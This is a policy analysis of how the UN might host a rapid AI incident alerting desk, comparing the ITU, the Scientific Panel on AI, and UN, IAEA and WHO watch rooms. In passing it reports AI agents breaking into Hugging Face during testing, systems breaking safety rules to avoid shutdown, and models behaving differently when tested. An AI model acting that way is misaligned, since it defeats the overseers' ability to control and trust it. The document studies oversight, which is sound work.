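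An interim damage report followed, apparently under this resolution. ITU (2026) lists the revised version, dated 7 October, more than five months after the Council acted. A second list from ITU (2026) shows that Iran submitted its own position and a request about the resolution's implementation on 7 November, two days before the Doha conference opened. A damage survey takes longer than a warning, so the five months do not show how quickly the ITU could send an alert. But the case illustrates how soon a technical task becomes a dispute when the facts point to a member state, as they often would in AI incidents.

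The ITU's remit has also long been disputed. Resolution 130 excludes national defense, national security, content and cybercrime from the ITU's cybersecurity work. The theft of a powerful model could involve at least two of these. The Internet Society wanted governments in Doha to reject proposals to make cybersecurity a theme of the ITU's strategic plan, and supported AI studies only within the ITU's technical remit. It is concerned that governments will use the ITU to take control of matters they now settle elsewhere with engineers, companies and civil society.

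Supporters can fairly reply that an alerting desk would not control anything, whether by assigning internet addresses, approving models or telling a company how to run its network. But governments that distrust the ITU also consider what might come next. A desk that starts by receiving reports could later seek the power to require them, and it would need some of that power to work well.

The ITU's International Telecommunication Regulations are a treaty on services that cross borders, and a revised version could in theory include a duty to report AI incidents. But few documents divide the ITU's members more. At a conference in Dubai in 2012, 89 states signed a new version and 55 did not, including the United States. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reports that, before the Doha conference, African states were still proposing changes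 to how members review the regulations. The Internet Society was also warning against another treaty conference. A separate short treaty on AI incidents would probably be easier to negotiate than an article in the regulations.

The most obvious objection to the ITU is its shortage of AI evaluators. It could borrow experts from the AI safety institutes, but so could the Secretariat's technology office, so borrowing gives neither an advantage. The technology office can also take a serious case directly to the UN Secretary-General, whereas an ITU official would first have to persuade another organization to take it up.

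Dividing the work as Early Warnings for All does makes more sense. A unit in the Secretariat would decide when to warn, and the ITU would provide the message format, test delivery to every country and train national contact points, as it already trains cyber incident teams. An ITU study group could begin by drafting standard AI labels for CAP, including a separate field for doubt about the cause. This would fit the priority on AI standards that governments announced in Doha, and it could start before they choose a host.

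## Whether the Scientific Panel on AI can issue rapid alerts

The Panel's members know far more about AI than the staff of ODET or the ITU, but they have no incoming reports, no duty roster and no mandate to tell governments what to do. Their first response to a specific incident took about two months. The UN nevertheless calls the Panel an "early-warning system", so an official facing an emergency might expect it to issue rapid alerts.

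### The mandate and the five steps

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, sets out the Panel's mandate without mentioning incidents or alerts. Under paragraph 1(a), Panel members produce assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". They deliver these in one annual summary report, with thematic briefs when they consider them necessary. A hospital's notification about a faulty model is not existing research, and no government or company has to send the Panel such notifications. Panel members may consult outside experts informally, so a member could call an engineer at the model's developer, but the engineer would not have to share anything and her employer might forbid it.

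Triage would suit the Panel's members better, because the resolution lets them form working groups in which a few specialists could assess a case together. But the Assembly limited the Panel to non-military matters, and in the first hours of a cyberattack, nobody may know who is behind it. If a stolen model were used to attack a power grid, the members might have to find out whether a military was responsible before they knew if they could discuss the case.

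The panel's members can decide what to write about, since they can issue a brief without asking any government. The resolution is slightly ambiguous about whether they can publish briefs separately, because it describes one annual report "including" thematic briefs. A government that disliked a brief could argue that it belonged in the annual report, although the members have already published one brief separately.

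Sending an alert would be harder. The Panel's members present their report at the yearly Global Dialogue, its co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year, and it has no list of contact points. Its work must also be "non-prescriptive", so in the sample message about Model D, the members could fill in the description but not the instruction to stop using the model. A careful hospital would infer that it should stop using the model, but a ministry with little AI expertise might not.

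The Panel cannot escalate a case, because it has no power to call governments together. It also has no money for overnight staff. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources" and encouraged donors to contribute openly.

### Warnings about trends and alerts about events

The United Nations FAQ on the Panel uses "early-warning" or a similar phrase five times, and says that regular assessments will help policymakers anticipate risks instead of reacting to them. Such assessments warn about trends, such as AI agents disobeying instructions more often, whereas an alert is about a specific event, such as one version of one model giving patients the wrong doses since Friday. A government can use a trend warning months later to fund a safety institute or change what it buys, but an alert about the wrong doses would be nearly worthless by the following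 week.

In its preliminary report of 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that existing oversight could not adequately manage the growing risk of losing control of AI agents. That same month, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face during internal testing (Common Dreams, *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*). The Panel was right about the trend, but an annual report could not have told Hugging Face's security staff what was in their systems or how to remove it.

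### How the Panel has worked so far

The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and come from 37 countries. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 applicants, and the United States voted against their appointment. At the launch of the preliminary report, co-chair Maria Ressa said the members include physicists, doctors, economists and computer scientists, plus a philosopher and a journalist. Ressa is the journalist and co-founded the news site Rappler. Her co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a professor in Montréal and co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety.

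Secretary-General António Guterres told the Panel's members at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, that they would set their own working methods and form working groups within a few months, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The Panel therefore chooses some of the procedures that slow it down.

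One such choice is how the members reach agreement. The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that a group this varied moves toward the center, because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This process works well for a report that many governments will trust, but in the first hours of an incident, 40 people from different fields might agree only that something had gone wrong.

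#### What the preliminary report says about incidents

The members treat incident reporting as one part of monitoring AI systems after release. They mention the EU's reporting duties and the incident databases kept by the OECD and MIT, and compare the growth of such databases to safety practice in older high-risk industries. They also want reporting rules for AI agents to consider who is responsible for an agent and who actually controls it. None of this is a proposal for alerts, which the members would probably have considered outside their mandate.

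There is no scientific guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems have broken safety rules to avoid being shut down. Some models can also recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. Government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share. A model that passed its safety tests might therefore still be the cause of an incident, and a duty officer who relied on those results could close the case too early.

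The report centers on a problem the members call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. An alerting function faces the same dilemma over hours instead of years, and the members' way of working favors waiting for evidence.

#### How long the work took

The preliminary report came out 120 days after the Panel's first meeting. Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half, using figures through May. That is very fast for an international scientific assessment, but by the launch she already felt that May was a while ago.

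The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. In July, its members had planned briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and financial markets, and had left room for pressing issues. Within weeks they used that room for this brief, which they released before UN editors had finished editing it so that world leaders would have it during the General Assembly's High-Level Week.

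In the brief, the members treat control of an autonomous AI system as lost once people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut it down. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio explained that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that permits it, and that all three were present in the Hugging Face incident. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat their uncertainty about one as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable.

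They found failures in network isolation, login credential handling, monitoring and the response. Any company that runs similar tests could use that list to check its own defenses, but the list would have been far more useful in July.

### What lets scientists warn quickly

Scientific bodies can be much slower than the Panel. In December 2015, governments meeting in Paris invited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to write a special report on 1.5°C of warming, which the IPCC approved in October 2018. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) explains that representatives of 195 governments approve each IPCC summary for policymakers line by line. A full IPCC assessment usually takes five to seven years.

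The International AI Safety Report needs approval from fewer people. The British government and its partners commissioned it at a summit in November 2023, and Bengio chairs this project too. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on the first edition, but the chair had full editorial control. After that edition appeared in January 2025, Bengio and his colleagues decided that a yearly report was too slow for the field. They published a Key Update on AI capabilities in October 2025 and another on safeguards six weeks later. Delegating authority to one person evidently speeds up publication, although these updates still covered trends and relied largely on published research.

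#### The emergency committees

The emergency committees under the International Health Regulations are closer to what an AI alerting function needs. The WHO keeps a roster of experts, and the Director-General picks a group from it to suit each disease. WHO staff collect the reports and speak to the affected governments before the group meets, usually by video. The experts then advise the Director-General, who makes the decision.

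In July 2022, nine members of the WHO committee on mpox opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one anyway, two days after the meeting. If the decision had required consensus, the argument might have continued while the disease spread. Leaving the decision to the Director-General also protected the scientists, who could disagree openly because they were not answerable for it. But the committee depended on WHO staff who were at work before it met, so a body modeled on it would need similar staff.

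#### The asteroid network

The International Asteroid Warning Network connects observatories and research institutes that look for asteroids on course to hit Earth. It grew out of recommendations that the General Assembly welcomed in 2013. Its members agreed in advance to issue a warning whenever an object more than about 10 meters across has more than a 1 percent chance of impact. Other thresholds guide the response; for example, space agencies should start considering a mission if the object is larger than 50 meters and might hit within 50 years.

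On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4, which was between 40 and 90 meters across and might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. On 27 January 2025, the estimated chance of impact rose above 1 percent. The International Asteroid Warning Network issued a warning two days later, when the estimate was 1.3 percent, and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs passed the warning on to governments. The estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February. New observations then lowered it to 0.28 percent on 20 February and 0.004 percent by 24 February.

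The astronomers knew when they sent the warning that the asteroid would probably miss. They sent it because they had already agreed that a 1 percent chance of impact was enough, so they didn't have to debate that week whether it would frighten people. They also stated the probability, so they could withdraw the warning a few weeks later without having to admit a mistake. A host that warned about AI incidents under a published rule could keep its credibility after false alarms in the same way.

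The table compares these bodies with the Panel.

| Body | Incoming data | Threshold | Who decides | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel's special report on 1.5°C | Published research | None | Governments, line by line | 34 months from invitation to approval |
| Key Updates of the International AI Safety Report | Mostly published research | None | The chair and writers | Two updates, six weeks apart |
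| WHO emergency committee | Reports collected by WHO staff | Legal definition of an emergency | The Director-General, after hearing the experts | Two days after the 2022 mpox meeting |
| Asteroid network | Telescope observations | 1 percent chance of impact, above about 10 meters | Coordinators who apply the agreed rule | Two days after 2024 YR4 passed the threshold |
| The Panel's first thematic brief | Published research and accounts of the incident | None | The members | About two months after OpenAI's disclosure |

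The asteroid network has an easier job because astronomers can observe an asteroid without anyone's permission, calculate the odds of impact from the laws of motion, and improve them with each new observation. With AI, the company usually holds the logs, and nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a stolen model will cause a disaster. Two days was also quick enough for an asteroid whose possible impact was nearly eight years away.

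An AI threshold would therefore have to be based on kinds of events instead of probabilities. Gomez and colleagues propose immediate triggers of this kind, such as the theft of a dangerous model or a system that has escaped its developer's control.

### Could a thematic brief become an alert?

The Panel could work considerably faster without a new resolution. Nothing in its mandate requires all 40 members to approve a brief. The members could form a standing group of five or six specialists in AI security and let the co-chairs publish a short text once the group agreed, with room for other members to record objections. On the page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the members have already promised briefs on "emerging or fast-moving issues". If the facts of an incident were public, such a group might produce a brief in a week or two. That is a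 guess, but the members wrote the whole preliminary report in about six weeks.

Getting from two weeks to a few hours would be harder. If the members shared a round-the-clock roster equally, each would cover just over four hours a week, and they live in enough time zones to avoid most night work. But the member on duty would sometimes be an economist who had to judge whether somebody had copied a model's weights. The members also have other jobs and travel often. Ressa presented the preliminary report from Amsterdam's airport, which would be a poor place to read a developer's confidential logs.

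Even a well-organized group of specialists would learn about most incidents from the news, because nobody has to notify the Panel. The Assembly could ask governments to notify it and could pay for duty officers to receive the notifications. But this would create a new alerting office under the Panel's name, and there seems to be little reason to put 40 part-time scientists in charge of it.

### The risk to the Panel's independence

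At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. The co-chairs replied that recommendations were not their job. Bengio said making them would politicize the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence, and Ressa thought the report was usable in both Washington and Beijing because it contained none. Telling hospitals in an alert to stop using an American or Chinese product would be a much more pointed recommendation than the one the co-chairs had declined to make.

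An alert would also invite questions about the panel's members. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), published in Tech Policy Press, criticises the preliminary report for naming its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. The report also lacks declarations of the members' individual interests, although the resolution requires members to disclose conflicts. Tucker and colleagues note that none of this proves outside influence. But some members come from the private sector, and a company whose product was the subject of an alert would ask whether any of them worked for its competitors.

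Readers can check the references in a scientific report, but an alert may depend on logs that a company provided in confidence. The Panel would then be asking governments to trust it without showing them its evidence. The Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference during its session that begins in September 2027, and an alert that embarrassed a powerful member state shortly before that decision could make renewal less likely.

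Some of this worry is overstated. The first brief was about a named American company, so the members can evidently discuss a company's failures without giving up their neutrality. The asteroid network has shown that scientists can issue a warning, withdraw it and keep their reputation. But asteroid warnings don't involve a company whose home government might object. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific bodies of this kind decline when they lose the balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. The Panel is still building its reputation, and a disputed alert could considerably reduce its influence on slower-moving questions, where it is already useful.

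If the Panel issued the alerts, it could also no longer judge them impartially. Someone will need to check afterwards which warnings were right, which came too late and whether the thresholds were sensible, and the Panel is the obvious candidate.

### Carnegie's case for separate bodies

Pouget and colleagues made a related argument a year before the Panel existed, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace after a workshop it held with Oxford University's Martin School in July 2024. They concluded that no single institution could be inclusive, quick and scientifically rigorous at once. Involving more governments makes a report more legitimate but slower, and relying on peer-reviewed research leaves out the latest information, which companies hold.

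They proposed two bodies. Through one, the UN would work with governments on broad reports over cycles of several years, much as the climate panel does. The other, led mainly by independent scientists and perhaps hosted by the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council, would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. They warned against a purely scientist-led process under the UN, which they thought could weaken the treatment of AI's risks and still fail to win over governments.

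The Assembly set up something very close to what Pouget and colleagues had warned against. The Panel's members write its reports, and neither governments nor UN officials review or approve the findings. So far the results are better than Pouget and colleagues feared. The Panel produced a broad report in four months, and its members were frank about loss of control even though they also had to cover farming, schools and jobs. A second body would also have drawbacks. The first International AI Safety Report involved only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, and if two scientific bodies disagreed about a danger, every government would have an excuse to believe whichever it preferred.

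The warning about dilution still has some force, since Ressa described the preliminary report as the minimum that everyone could accept. The argument that slow and fast work need different institutions applies even more strongly to alerts, because the faster of Carnegie's two bodies would publish only once a year. If annual and multi-year reports are too different to come from the same organization, neither organization is the right place for a duty desk staffed at night.

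The desk could still be inside the UN, as the separate unit within ODET, with the Panel's members advising it as the emergency committees advise the WHO. Individual members could join a roster of experts the duty officer could call, provided anyone who advised on an alert stayed out of the later review. The members could also publish evidence on which kinds of events tend to come before serious harm, which governments could use to agree on triggers.

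The Panel's members wrote in their preliminary report that they were ready to take on new tasks from member states. Governments could assign these tasks at the 2027 review. The members could start now on a thematic brief about the evidence for alert triggers, which would fit their existing mandate.

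## The UN's existing round-the-clock watch rooms and their fitness for AI alerts

Several parts of the UN already keep staff on duty overnight to watch for emergencies, and an AI alerting desk could build on these arrangements. Staff in the Secretariat's watch room in New York could take the first call about an incident, but their job is to inform UN leaders, not to warn governments. The rooms in Vienna and Geneva do warn governments, so their procedures are better ones to copy, but their experts specialize in radiation and disease rather than AI.

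### The watch room in New York

The UN Operations and Crisis Centre (UNOCC) opened in January 2013. Officials created it by merging the separate centers run by the peacekeeping and security departments, to pool staff and give UN leaders one account of each crisis. Five other UN bodies, including those for human rights and humanitarian aid, lent staff. *Improving U.N. Situational Awareness* (Willmot 2017) put the staff at about 30, of whom only three were analysts. The recent budget cuts may have reduced that number.

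The watch room draws on the news media and on UN offices around the world. Peacekeeping missions send headquarters daily and weekly situation reports, plus a "flash" report after a special incident (United Nations, 2026). According to UNITAR (2013), the UN's training and research institute, UNOCC staff use such material to write a daily report, issue alerts about major events and connect senior officials by telephone at any hour.

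The watch room's reports are written for the UN's own leaders. If a health ministry called at night about a faulty AI dosing model, the watch officer could reach the Secretary-General's staff by phone within minutes, but she would have no standing instruction to warn other countries.

UNOCC's founders did not need governments' permission because they used existing posts. An AI desk could start the same way, with staff on loan from ODET and the ITU. But departments can recall the staff they lend, and Willmot found that UNOCC could not be sure of keeping the people it borrowed. Governments might also object more strongly to a desk that sends warnings about their companies than to one that briefs the Secretary-General.

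Member states have resisted less ambitious ideas than an AI alert desk. When the Secretary-General asked for a military information service in the peacekeeping department, the General Assembly approved only a smaller team. Many developing countries were wary of anything that resembled intelligence work. An AI desk that studied the logs of a stolen model could arouse the same suspicion. Limiting the desk to published information and whatever governments and companies chose to send would help.

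Willmot judged UNOCC good at monitoring and reporting but weak at analysis. Departments did not always cooperate with the center, which had no authority to make them, and its three analysts were too few. Her criticism is more persuasive than her praise because she helped set up UNOCC.

UNOCC lacks specialists, so it receives satellite analysis from a UNITAR team at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, through named contacts on both sides. The watch officers do not have to interpret raw images themselves. An AI safety institute could supply a short technical judgment in the same way if it had someone on call.

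The merger of the watch rooms has been less successful. The security department (UNDSS) gave its communications center to UNOCC in 2013 but now has its own round-the-clock room again, according to its job notice *Operations Assistant*. The room's shift workers monitor threats to UN staff and brief the department's leaders. An AI desk inside UNOCC could also split off if the office paying for it wanted its own reports.

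### How the atomic agency warns governments

The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna, set up by the agency in 2005, is the best working example of what an AI alerting desk would do. It has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby, according to the IAEA's *From Preparedness to Resilience*.

A government reports to the IAEA through USIE, a secure website open only to registered users. The IAEA's duty manager confirms with the country's contact point that the report is genuine, then publishes it on the site, which automatically alerts the other users. More than 1,500 people in 173 member states have access to USIE, as do 21 international organizations. The IAEA also keeps a database of every official contact point.

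On 1 January 2024, an earthquake struck Japan at 07:10 universal time. Just over an hour later, the duty manager at the International Atomic Energy Agency learned through USIE, the agency's website for exchanging emergency information, that the earthquake might have affected six nuclear power plants. Japan reported at midday that all its plants were operating normally. The agency posted this on USIE, where other governments received it within seconds, and reassured the public on social media.

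The case is a more useful model because no plant had failed. Japanese officials reported without waiting for proof of damage, and the agency could close the matter the same day. An AI developer that noticed an intruder near its model files could likewise tell the host that it was checking for a theft. If nothing was missing, the host would send a second message saying so. Governments would gradually learn that a notification does not necessarily mean a disaster has occurred.

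The law requires governments to report only accidents that could affect other countries, but the agency also encourages them to report smaller events that might worry the public. In a typical year in the late 2010s, it learned of roughly 200 events involving radiation, most of them minor. An AI desk would probably need a similar flow of small cases to stay in practice, because officers who handled only one real notification a year would be slow to respond to it.

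#### Thresholds and outside help

Scientists have calculated in advance the radiation levels at which people should evacuate or take shelter. The agency's software shows these levels as colors on a map, so the duty manager does not have to interpret every reading at night. Another tool shows the state of a reactor in a simple diagram, using data from the country concerned.

AI has no measure as exact as a radiation dose, but a host could still plan part of its response in advance. A duty officer could have a card for each event that Gomez and colleagues would have reported immediately. The card for a stolen model could list the developers to call, the questions to ask, and the warning she could send before the answers came back. To judge whether the model was dangerous, she would still need results from tests run by people who had worked with it, ideally before the theft.

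The IAEA also keeps a register of experts and equipment that countries are prepared to lend each other after an accident. The AI safety institutes could join a similar register, each listing what it can test, which languages its staff speak and how quickly they can begin. Such a register would be easier to negotiate than a permanent international team, because an institute could still decline a request. The host could also call a different institute if the first belonged to the government under suspicion.

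#### Drills and the silence from Iran

Contact lists go out of date quickly, so the IAEA tests them. In 2024, it ran two exercises to check its communication channels, with 119 contact points taking part in February and 123 in August. Even if each represented a different country, nearly a third of the 173 member states with access to USIE were missing from each exercise. Some may have chosen not to take part, but the turnout is still sobering for a system backed by a treaty and decades of practice.

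The agency also holds several harder exercises. In one, hosted by Pakistan in October 2024, 47 member states worked through a simulated emergency for ten hours, and 32 agency staff took part. In another, the agency practiced keeping its operation running through a disruption. An organization hosting AI alerts would need a version of that second exercise in which its email had failed or an attacker was reading it.

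A tested contact point can still fail to respond. During the attacks on Iran in early 2026, the agency's staff repeatedly tried to contact the country's nuclear regulator. On 2 March, the agency's head told its governing board that nobody had replied (IAEA, 2026). The centre was still working around the clock in June, with experts ready to travel to the region (IAEA, 2026).

The agency still had some information in March, because the countries bordering Iran could measure radiation on their own territory and had found nothing unusual. Neighboring countries have no equivalent instrument for AI. If a government and its leading developer both stopped answering, the body hosting the AI alerting function would have to rely on customers, security researchers and journalists for information.

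### What WHO does with incomplete reports

WHO is better prepared for governments that report late or say little. Its staff use software to search news and other public sources for signs of an outbreak. They also receive notifications from each country's focal point, which normally deals with one of WHO's six regional offices. Before Covid-19, WHO said it picked up several thousand signals a month, followed up about 300 and investigated about 30.

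When a signal looks serious, WHO asks the country to confirm it. Staff in the country, the region and Geneva then assess the risk together and, if other governments need to know, post the information on a password-protected site for the national focal points. WHO records a few hundred events a year in this system, so the great majority of signals never become events. An organization hosting AI alerts that searched the news for incidents should expect at least as much noise, since people now blame AI for all sorts of ordinary computer failures.

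The first week of Covid-19 shows how slow this can be. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a public notice from Wuhan's health authorities about pneumonia cases, and the search software found a report of the same cases on ProMED, an online outbreak news service. WHO asked China for more information on 1 January. Chinese officials replied on 3 January, and WHO posted an account for all governments on 5 January.

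That was five days after the first signal, although everyone involved had procedures, contact points and staff on duty. Most of the delay came from waiting for China and then preparing the text. WHO already had the power to share unofficial information if a government would not cooperate, but its staff needed China's help to learn more and had reason not to offend it. An AI host would be in much the same position with a developer, so it should set a time limit, perhaps two hours for an urgent case, after which the duty officer sends a short warning labelled as unconfirmed.

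WHO could hardly take on the AI desk, because it has no remit for banks or power grids and the United States left the organization in January 2026. Its focal points would still help when an AI failure threatened patients. The host could send WHO a copy of the alert, and WHO could pass it to officials who know how to contact hospitals.

### Automatic alerts for disasters

The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, and the European Commission have run the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System since 2004. For an earthquake, its software combines the magnitude and depth with the number of people nearby to estimate how much foreign help the country may need. It then issues a green, orange or red alert by email and on a public website, and nobody has to approve the first message. Relief teams use a separate online forum, run by OCHA, to tell each other what they are sending.

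This works because the data come from seismometers, so nobody has to ask a government for them. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an automatic test that runs on widely used models every hour and raises an alarm when the answers change. Such a test could not detect a theft, but it might have caught the model that gave dangerous drug doses if it had included questions about doses.

OCHA has more people and money for this kind of work than any other part of the UN. Willmot considered its reports among the best but found that they dealt mostly with numbers and past events. Officials who know how to organize aid after a flood would have little advantage over UNOCC's staff in judging a suspicious AI incident.

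### The cyber directory and the UN's own security team

The closest digital arrangement is a global directory of contact points for serious cyber incidents, which lists telephone numbers and addresses. Governments in a General Assembly working group agreed in 2023 to create it, and the UN's disarmament office opened it in May 2024. Each state can name a diplomat and a technical expert. By 2025, more than 110 states had joined.

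The disarmament office keeps the directory up to date and sends test messages to see who replies. It has also organized a simulation exercise and drafted a template that one government can use to ask another for help. In July 2025, governments agreed to keep the directory as part of a permanent UN mechanism on cybersecurity, which was due to begin work in 2026.

Governments use the directory to contact each other directly. If Kenya suspects that an attack came through servers in Brazil, its expert can find the right person in Brazil and write to her. The UN's staff do not receive the report, judge it or warn a third country that may be next. The Brazilian expert has no obligation to help. The directory would give an AI alerting function a person to contact, which is the last step in its work, but almost nothing for the earlier steps.

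Even so, the directory is probably the quickest way to build an AI contact list. Many governments would give AI incidents to the same technical team, at least at first, because an early report may be hard to tell from an ordinary cyberattack. The host should ask each government to confirm this choice instead of copying the names. The directory came out of difficult negotiations on international security, and a government that agreed to discuss cyberattacks may not have agreed to receive warnings about medical software. More than 70 states would also have to name someone for the first time.

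Outside the watch rooms, the UN has staff who specialize in reading system logs at its International Computing Centre. The centre runs computer systems for dozens of UN organizations, and its security team monitors their networks and shares information about threats. This team could help an AI desk tell a break-in from a technical fault. But it sees the logs of UN bodies because they hire it to, and it has no similar access to an AI developer's logs.

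### What an AI desk could borrow

| Existing service | Who receives its warnings | What starts a warning | Most useful part for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNOCC | UN leaders | Reports from UN offices and the media | Staff awake at night |
| IAEA's emergency centre | Governments and some international organizations | A government's report or another sign of danger | Secure website, contact database and drills |
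| WHO's event monitoring | National focal points, sometimes the public | Notifications and signals from public sources | A way to check unofficial reports |
| Disaster alert system | Relief workers, governments and the public | Automatic measurements | Warnings without prior approval |
| Cyber directory | One government contacts another | That government's decision | Contacts in more than 110 states |
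| International Computing Centre | UN organizations | Activity on their networks | Analysts who can read logs |

The useful parts of the existing watch rooms belong to different organizations, and the AI desk would have to copy some of them instead of sharing them. The IAEA, for example, might lend its exercise manuals but would not want reports of faulty chatbots on a website that governments need during a nuclear accident. A separate site with the same basic functions would be safer, and it need not be expensive because its users would mostly exchange short messages.

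None of these services has a team whose job is to assess how AI models behave, which is different work from ordinary computer security. If an AI agent deletes a company's records, a security analyst can find out which account gave the command. Someone also has to work out whether the agent misunderstood its instructions, followed a malicious message or pursued a goal its user never gave it, because in the last two cases other customers may be in danger. That may require repeating the task many times with small changes.

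The UN could borrow such people, but another UN experiment suggests some caution. The peacekeeping department's military assessment team had 12 officers on loan from their national armed forces. Willmot reports that governments at first nominated too few people with the right experience, and that the officers kept strong ties to their home institutions. Analysts on loan from safety institutes could have the same divided loyalties, so a UN official should make the decision.

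Access to company logs is harder to arrange because no part of the UN has it. The host could sign agreements in advance under which each major developer names an engineer to answer calls at night. The logs would stay with the company, and the engineer would answer set questions, such as which version is affected and whether the same fault has appeared elsewhere. The host would still have to trust the answers, though for models that anyone can download, it could ask an institute to reproduce the fault, which would give the company a good reason to be honest.

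### How many people one post needs

A round-the-clock desk is harder to staff than it sounds. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 8,760 hours of work a year, and shifts must overlap so that each officer can explain the open cases to the next. The calculation below assumes three eight-hour shifts a day and the UN's usual 30 days of annual leave. Its allowances for sickness and training are estimates.

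| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to cover | 365 days × 24 hours | 8,760 hours |
| Handovers | 3 a day × 30 minutes × 365 | 548 hours |
| Total work | 8,760 + 548 | 9,308 hours |
| Days one person works | 261 weekdays − 30 leave − 10 public holidays − 7 sickness − 8 training | 206 days |
| Hours one person works | 206 × 8 | 1,648 hours |
| **People needed for one post** | 9,308 ÷ 1,648 | **5.6** |

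Six people are therefore the minimum, and seven would be more sensible. If one of six resigned, the other five would each have to work about 233 days a year, but only 221 weekdays remain after leave and public holidays. They would have no time for training and would be working overtime even if nobody fell ill. Keeping two people on duty would take at least twelve.

Dividing the desk among New York, Geneva and Bangkok would let most officers work during the day, which might make them easier to recruit and less likely to make mistakes. It would not reduce the number of officers needed, because the desk would still have to cover the same hours, including weekends. The extra handovers between cities might cause confusion in a long case.

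By the same arithmetic, UNOCC's three analysts could never provide analysis at all hours. An AI desk should not try to either. A duty officer has to be awake to answer calls, but an analyst can sleep at home and be woken by phone when needed. Five analysts could each be on call about one week in five and spend the rest of their time on ordinary cases, drills and visits to developers.

### The smallest workable addition

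Under the cheapest arrangement, a small unit in ODET with its own mandate would make the decisions, and UNOCC would answer the calls, which its watch officers could do in addition to their present work.

In the earlier example of the health ministry's report about drug doses, the watch officer calls the ministry's contact point on the number listed in the directory to confirm that the report is genuine. She then fills in a form that asks for the model, its version and the countries affected, and wakes the analyst on call. She does not need to understand how the model works, but she would need a few days of training and regular practice.

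The analyst calls the developer's engineer and, if necessary, a safety institute. She can send governments a short warning on her own authority when a report meets a published threshold, such as similar injuries in two countries. For anything more serious or less clear, she calls the head of the unit or a deputy, one of whom is always available. UNOCC informs the Secretary-General at the same time but does not wait for his approval. Governments could receive a first warning within an hour or two if the developer answered, and at the two-hour limit if it did not.

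This version needs a head, five analysts, one of whom could serve as deputy, and someone to manage the contact points. ODET provides legal and administrative help. The staff would cost about $1.5 million a year at the rates used for a full Secretariat office. Secure channels and exercises would add $1 million and other expenses about $130,000, for a total of roughly $2.6 million, compared with $4.72 million for an office that employed its own duty officers.

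Relying on the existing watch officers would save money, but they would also have other emergencies to follow. A cyberattack during a war could easily lead to an AI report on the same night that UN staff were asking New York for help, and the officer might put the AI report aside. To guard against this, the unit could have the website alert its analyst directly whenever a notification stayed unopened for ten minutes. If calls became frequent, governments would have to pay for a separate duty officer.

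The Secretary-General could test much of this before asking for a permanent budget. ODET could collect contact points from willing countries, and UNOCC could call all of them on a Sunday and record who answered. If far fewer answered than the 119 contact points in the atomic agency's exercise, it would make little sense to spend money on better software first.

The small unit would be adequate for a warning, but it could not manage a crisis lasting weeks. The atomic agency used more than 30 staff in each of its eight-hour response exercises. At that rate, a round-the-clock response would need about 90 people in three shifts, which is one reason the agency keeps more than 200 on standby. Five AI analysts would be exhausted within days, so the UN would have to bring in people from other organizations.

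## Temporary crisis bodies: the 2014 Ebola mission and the emergency platform

In September 2014, the Secretary-General announced a new mission against Ebola. The General Assembly approved it two days later, and he ordered its first teams to be in West Africa three days after that. A temporary body like this could supply the extra people that a small AI alerting unit would need in a crisis lasting weeks. It could not do the alerting itself, because it would be created only after the crisis was known. The World Health Organization had known about the Ebola outbreak for almost six months before the mission existed. A later Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an "emergency platform" to make such responses faster and more predictable, but governments removed it from the relevant part of the 2024 Pact for the Future.

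### Six months of warnings

The Ebola outbreak began in Guinea in December 2013, and laboratories identified the virus the following March. On 31 March, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the spread was unprecedented, and a WHO spokesman publicly disagreed. In June, the charity called the epidemic out of control. According to internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015, WHO officials had worried that declaring an emergency might anger the affected countries or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August 2014.

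*The Mission to Stop Ebola* (Lupel and Snyder, 2017) recounts that reported cases rose from 528 on 18 June to 5,335 on 14 September. Treatment centers were turning patients away, and aid workers hesitated to go because nobody could guarantee to fly them out if they fell ill. WHO's estimate of the money it needed rose from $71 million to $600 million in about a month.

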